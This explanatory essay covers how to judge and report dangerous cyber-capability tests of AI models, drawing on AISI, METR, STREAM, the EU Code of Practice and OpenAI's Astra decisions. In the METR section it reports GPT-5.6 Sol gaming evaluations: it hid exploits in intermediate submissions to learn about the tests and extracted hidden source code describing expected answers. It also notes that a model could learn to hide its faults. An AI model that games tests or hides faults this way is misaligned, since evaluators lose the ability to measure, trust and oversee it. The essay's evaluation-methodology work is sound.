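AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that completed the 32-step simulated attack, show how much a handful of repeats can settle. In April 2026 the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 3 of 10. AISI gave no intervals with these counts, but they follow from the same calculation as before:

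| Model | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer version is better at this attack, though it may well be. If both versions had the same success rate, a gap of three or more completed attacks could occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The better evidence of improvement is the second simulation, Cooling Tower, which only the newer version completed.

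The counts provide more evidence on whether the successes were luck. A chain of 32 steps has few places where a lucky guess would get the model to the end, and the luck would have to recur to produce three completions in ten attempts. The failed attempts are also useful evidence. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* observes that an average pass rate can flatten important nuances. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, and the seven that failed averaged about 18. A model that regularly gets past the halfway point and sometimes reaches the end seems to have a real but unreliable ability. The three completions would be harder to explain if the other seven attempts had all stalled at step two.

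However, repeats in the same simulation can't rule out a fault in the simulation. If it contained an accidental shortcut, GPT-5.5 and both versions of Mythos Preview could all have found it. GPT-5.5's success does make it less likely that Mythos Preview succeeded because Anthropic's training data happened to contain the solution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics have used the similarity between the two models to argue that people should worry less about Mythos. That is a fair point about whether Mythos is exceptional, but a similar result from a rival's model is also slight evidence that the successes were real.

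The main protection against hidden shortcuts is AISI's manual review of the transcripts behind its published results, which would include those of the successful attempts. But neither of AISI's two posts about the attack describes the review of those attempts or mentions another team repeating them. AISI expects such checking to get harder because faster release cycles pressure outside evaluators to finish quickly.

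The test conditions favoured the model in ways that further repeats wouldn't reveal. AISI didn't penalise actions that would have set off security alerts, so the results may make the model look more capable than it is. AISI also allowed 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might succeed more often than 3 times in 10.

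### Another team, and human experts

Having outsiders repeat the test is less informative if they use the developer's test machines, because they will run the same server, with the same script in the same folder, and repeat the same fault. The outside team should instead build its own server from a written description of the task and write its own grader. Its staff should also not know how attempt 50 succeeded, so that they can't give hints about the method.

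A human expert can reproduce the result without the model. If the model reports a flaw in a widely used program rather than in a practice server, the expert can install the official release on a clean machine and follow the model's steps. If the steps work, the flaw is real, because the test's grader, flag and leftover files are not on the expert's machine and cannot have produced the result.

Reproduction by an expert can also help check for contamination, provided somebody first searches the public records of known flaws. If nobody had described the flaw before, the model can't have memorised a description of it, though it could have adapted a published report of a similar one.

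The expert can't confirm who found the flaw, because the steps will work just as well if a tester suggested the vulnerable function halfway through the attempt. To check this, the developer needs the transcript or new attempts run without human help.

A genuine exploit can fail to reproduce. Some exploits depend on timing or on how a program arranges its memory, and they may work on one machine and crash on another. Before calling the model's claim false, the expert should ask for a copy of the original test machine and try the steps there. If they work only on that machine, the expert can compare the two machines file by file to find the difference. It may be a harmless setting that many real servers share, or something that only the testers would have put there.

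## Reporting a positive result and acting before it is settled

The developer in the example has run 14 new attempts from message 200 with the backup script deleted, and all of them failed. If the model could finish the attack one time in five without the script, 14 failures in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the original success probably depended on the script. But the build files are lost, and nobody knows whether a real server would have had such a script. The developer still has to report the result and decide what to do with the model in the meantime.

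### What the report should contain

"1 success out of 50" tells readers almost nothing about how the model got in, and "the model can break into company servers" claims too much. A useful report on attempt 50 would look something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The model can gain administrator rights on a badly maintained, undefended server |
| Attempts | 50, fixed in advance: 1 pass, 29 failures after trying, 20 refusals |
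| Elicitation | Exact model version, prompt, scaffold and budget; refusal training still active |
| Access | Command line and open internet |
| Human help | None during any attempt |
| Grader | A program that compares the submitted string with the flag; no passes in 200 control attempts with the flag removed |
| Review | Two readers, one from outside the company; a search of all 49 other transcripts for the flag |
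| Exclusions | None |
| Repeats | 14 from message 200 without the backup script, all failures |
| Remaining doubt | The testers may have left the script on the server by mistake |
| Editing | The communications team could ask for changes, and asked for none to the findings |

The refusals need a separate count. Readers can see from the entry on elicitation that the developer didn't try to train the refusals away, so the test may have underestimated the model. They can also estimate the false-pass rate themselves from the control attempts.

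Most people will read only the headline, so it should include the main doubt about the result. A suitable headline might be "In one of 50 attempts, the model took over an undefended practice server, using a password that the testers may have left there by mistake." If the developer mentions the possible mistake only in an appendix, people will probably quote the result without it.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the intent of the evaluation first among the things to state. The "claim tested" entry gives that intent for attempt 50.

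### STREAM and the EU Code of Practice

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose 28 criteria for reporting dangerous capability tests in a model report, the document a developer publishes about a new model. A reviewer gives the report one point, half a point or none for each criterion. The first version covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology, but they say it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

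The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. A developer that signs up must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules.

| Item | STREAM | EU Code, Measures 7.2 to 7.4 |
|---|---|---|
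| Attempts | Number of runs, with a measure of uncertainty | All relevant results, and how the developer ran the tests |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards and techniques | How the developer elicited the model |
| Grader | Who or what graded, how, and how well graders agreed | How the developer scored the tests |
| Sample outputs | At least one test item with an answer | At least five random samples from each relevant test, plus any that materially inform the view of a risk |
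| Review of passes | No separate item | No separate item |
| Doubts | Notable disagreements, and what would prove the conclusions wrong | Foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would fail |
| Editing rights | No separate item | Outside evaluators keep control over publishing their findings |

The rules on samples matter most for a lone success. Five transcripts picked at random from 50 have a 10% chance of including attempt 50, the only pass, so the AI Office could easily receive five failures. The Code's extra clause covers this case, because the transcript of the pass clearly bears on the risk. Under STREAM, a developer can earn full marks by giving an example and saying whether it is representative of the test's difficulty and relevance, so a typical failure would be enough.

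STREAM goes further on interpretation, giving credit to developers who say which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of its model answers, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the capability is absent, but a score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that it is present and calls for further testing. STREAM also asks developers to report how long they had to interpret the results before release. The developer in the example has a deadline a few weeks away, so it should give this information in the first paragraph of its report.

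Neither list has a separate item for whether evaluators read the transcripts of the passes or how many passes they threw out. The Code's list does include any information relevant to understanding the results, which would cover both. STREAM comes closest with its questions on quality control and agreement between graders, but two graders can agree that a submitted flag is correct without knowing that the model copied it from a website. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. They designed STREAM to assess reporting, so a model report can satisfy it even if the evaluation was badly flawed, provided outsiders can see the flaws.

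According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code's appendix on elicitation also requires test methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and that match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. The developer's test would probably fall short, since it counted 20 refusals that a capable attacker might have removed.

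### Withholding details without asking for blind trust

Publishing the full transcript of a dangerous success could help attackers repeat it. It would also spoil the test for future models, which might train on it. But if a developer withholds all the evidence, outsiders have only its word on whether the pass was genuine.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving the sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. In a sample question on modifying a pathogen, they redact the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps. They keep the structure of the task, the length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty ranking (54th percentile), so a reader can tell how hard the question was without learning how to answer it.

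The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from an evaluation by audience. The main findings and the study's limitations go to the public. Full threat models and detailed methods go to trusted networks, while private datasets and the model's specific vulnerabilities are restricted to the smallest group. If a model wrote 50 laboratory protocols and one worked, the developer could publish the count and the grading method. The working protocol itself would presumably be restricted to the smallest group.

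The outside body has to describe what it did in its statement. Writing only "We received the transcript" is of little use, but "We rebuilt the server, ran the exploit and gained administrator rights" is very useful and reveals nothing about the flaw.

The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the transcript, a short string computed from the whole file. Changing even one letter of the file would change the string. If a regulator obtains the transcript a year later, it can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the file since the developer published the report. A hash can't show that the file was genuine or complete to begin with, so the developer still needs an outside reviewer.

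Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the developer must give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but must submit without delay an interim version that gives its reasons for going ahead.

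### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of how to report a result that the evaluator doesn't trust. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

A grader would miss this kind of cheating. In one case, METR found that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

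All three figures have problems. Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures gives 11.3 hours, which may be too low. But any cheating METR failed to detect still counts as success and raises the figure, so 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower bound. Discarding the attempts gives 71 hours, but leaves so little data on long tasks that the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, but this credits the model with tasks it cheated on and is more than METR's tasks can reliably measure.

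METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

That is reasonable, but both supports have weaknesses. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores. An argument from the trend is weaker the more surprising a result is, because it depends on the model not having made a sudden jump, and a surprising result could mean that it has.

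METR had more direct evidence about the model's behaviour, because it had watched the model cheat. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI was willing to share incidents, since both suggest that somebody would also notice worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because such a model could have learned to hide them.

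Readers can also judge METR's position from the report. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This covers part of what the EU Code expects outside evaluators to receive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists access to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with enough information, time, computing power and staff.

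METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review the text and block some conclusions, but said it could freely publish anything that rested only on public information. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If an evaluator leaves out such limits, readers may assume it was free to publish whatever it concluded.

Other arrangements give the developer less control. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says it has published reports on its pre-release assessments independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. Under the EU Code, a developer's disclosure procedure can't delay or block an outside evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. That limit is part of the Code's rules on monitoring after release, so it wouldn't have helped an evaluator working before release.

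METR's summary does not give GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate. With it, readers could have seen how many attempts the three treatments handled differently.

### Confirm first, or take precautions first?

Suppose the developer in the example can finish its investigation in three weeks. It could treat the pass as unproven until then, or it could act now as if the pass might be genuine.

The best argument for waiting is that a model may pass a test without having the dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. OpenAI's automated tests are stand-ins for a real attack and may be easier. If a well-elicited model fails the easier version, it can probably be ruled out for the harder one, but a model that passes may or may not manage the real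 attack. This is consistent with Barnett and Thiergart's view that a success proves ability and a failure proves little, because they are referring to ability at the task the model completed.

Precautions also disrupt legitimate work. When OpenAI announced the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, it warned that they would sometimes slow or stop such work, including defending computer systems and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

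The argument for acting early is that safeguards take a long time to build. If the developer waits three weeks for certainty before starting work on them, it may have to choose between a long delay and a release without protection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), work on safeguards starts once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even if nobody has made a formal determination. The Code's Safety and Security chapter similarly requires developers to allow a safety margin for weaknesses in their own assessments, such as under-elicitation, and to take measures if they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

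The developer can take some precautions while it is still investigating the result. Before release, outsiders can't use the model, so the main risks during the investigation are that someone steals it or that it causes damage during testing. The developer can guard against those without postponing anything, by running the model only on isolated machines and limiting who has access. There is more reason to postpone publishing the model's weights, because anyone could then run and modify the model, and nobody could take the weights back if the pass turned out to be genuine.

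### When a 17% chance is enough

A simple rule makes the trade-off explicit. Let $q$ be the probability that the success is genuine, $L$ the expected loss from waiting if it is, and $C$ the cost of the precaution. Waiting costs $qL$ on average, and acting costs $C$ whether or not the success is genuine. So the developer should act if

$$qL > C$$

or, equivalently, if $q$ is greater than $C/L$.

Suppose $q$ is 17%, as in the earlier example of a pass by a weak model. Isolating the model for three weeks would cost \$50,000 in staff time and slower work, and the loss $L$ from not isolating it would average \$1 million if the ability is real. Then $qL$ is \$170,000, more than three times the cost of isolation, so the developer should isolate the model even though the pass is probably false.

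The same 17% doesn't justify every precaution. Suppose postponing the release by a month would cost \$4 million and avert an expected loss of \$10 million. Then $qL$ is only \$1.7 million, which is less than the cost of postponing, so the developer should keep its release date for now and continue to investigate. If the investigation raises $q$ above 40%, it should postpone.

The two sides have to cover the same period. $L$ is only the loss that the precaution would prevent while the question is open, which may be much less than the total harm the model could do. If reading one more transcript will settle the question by tomorrow, $L$ is small and the case for drastic action today is weak.

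$L$ is the weakest part of the rule. Someone who puts the harm at \$100 billion can justify spending \$10 million on a pass with a one in 10,000 chance of being genuine, so almost any unexplained pass would stop a release. But if the chance that waiting three weeks would lead to the disaster is only one in a million, even with a genuine ability, the expected loss falls to \$100,000. Neither figure comes from a measurement. The rule is still useful because it shows where people disagree. If two colleagues both accept a $q$ of 17% and a cost of \$50,000, they can stop arguing about the transcript, since their dispute is over $L$.

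### Repeated false alarms

If a developer acts whenever $q$ reaches 17%, and every alarm has exactly that chance of being genuine, it will act on about five false alarms for each real one. Ten alarms in a row would all be false about 16% of the time, and by the tenth, few people in the company would act quickly to isolate anything.

The simple rule leaves this out because it treats each alarm separately. If $D$ is the damage that a false alarm does to the response to later warnings, the developer should act only if

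$$qL > C+(1-q)D$$

In the example of the isolated model, the precaution stops being worthwhile once $D$ exceeds about \$145,000. That isn't much for a company whose staff or customers might start to ignore its warnings.

This objection is serious for public alarms but weaker for quiet precautions. A developer can move a model to isolated machines without announcing it, and only the people who work with the model need to know. If the developer has to make a public statement, it can say that it hasn't been able to rule the ability out and name the evidence that would settle the question, which makes a later withdrawal look less like a mistake.

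The developer can also learn from each false alarm. If attempt 50 turns out to have depended on a script that the testers left behind, they can remove it from every target they build. The false-pass rate should then fall, and the next pass will deserve more trust. Ten false alarms from the same fault indicate a problem with the organisation's testing, which a higher threshold for acting would only hide.

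Provisional measures also need an end date or a condition for lifting them. Otherwise a restriction meant to last three weeks could last a year because nobody wants to take responsibility for removing it, and $C$ would be many times what the developer assumed.

### What OpenAI's framework does with a positive result

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses one stage of testing to detect a possible dangerous capability and another to confirm it. The first stage, scalable evaluations, consists of automated tests that serve as proxies for the capability. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The second stage, deep dives, can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside evaluators.

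The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the scores. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or recommend a deep dive if it needs more evidence. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

One pass in 50 would probably leave the model below the chosen score, and the group could then conclude, without a deep dive, that the capability was absent. The framework also lets staff report noteworthy observations along with the scores, so the group could still learn of the success if somebody had read the transcript and thought it worth mentioning.

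This version dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it remained the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published at the same time to explain how it meets its legal obligations, keeps the same order: automated tests first, then further evidence to validate them. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

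The governance framework also says that OpenAI has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that they had. In terms of the rule, OpenAI acted on a $q$ well below certainty.

### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in what it called a precautionary and provisional step. It hadn't determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring those safeguards, but it could no longer clearly rule this out for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The measures combined stronger security against theft of the model with restrictions on a narrow range of weapons-related requests. Most users would seldom notice such narrow restrictions, which kept $C$ low.

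This decision did not rest on one success. McCaslin and colleagues note that the company's report on its Claude 4 models included a controlled trial of AI assistance with acquiring and planning bioweapons. They add that such a trial is worth less if outsiders can't examine how the company ran it.

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra in 2026 show both stages in quick succession. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and did not classify Astra as a Critical model.

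OpenAI acted anyway. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The difference between "cannot rule out" and a formal finding mattered in practice, because once a model is Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

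On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the score might reflect contamination, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack.

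In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system.

The two new vulnerabilities are the most convincing part of this evidence, because memorised reports can't explain them and V8's maintainers can confirm them independently. The perfect score adds much less, for the reason OpenAI gave.

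OpenAI's precautions delayed parts of Astra's development and release, although a two-week pause in some of its training was a response to the Hugging Face incident, not to Astra's test results. The early warning turned out to be correct, by OpenAI's account. That doesn't prove that 7 August was the right time to act, because a good decision on the evidence available could still have ended in a false alarm.

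The September announcement would be easier to check if it followed the list for attempt 50. It doesn't say how many attempts the expert-led attacks took or what the experts contributed. The experts' contribution matters because one way to meet the Critical threshold is to find and exploit new flaws in many hardened systems "without human intervention", while the announcement says Astra can do this "without a person guiding each step". If an expert chose the target, set up the tools and stepped in twice to abandon a dead end, the attack would fit the announcement's description but not the threshold's.
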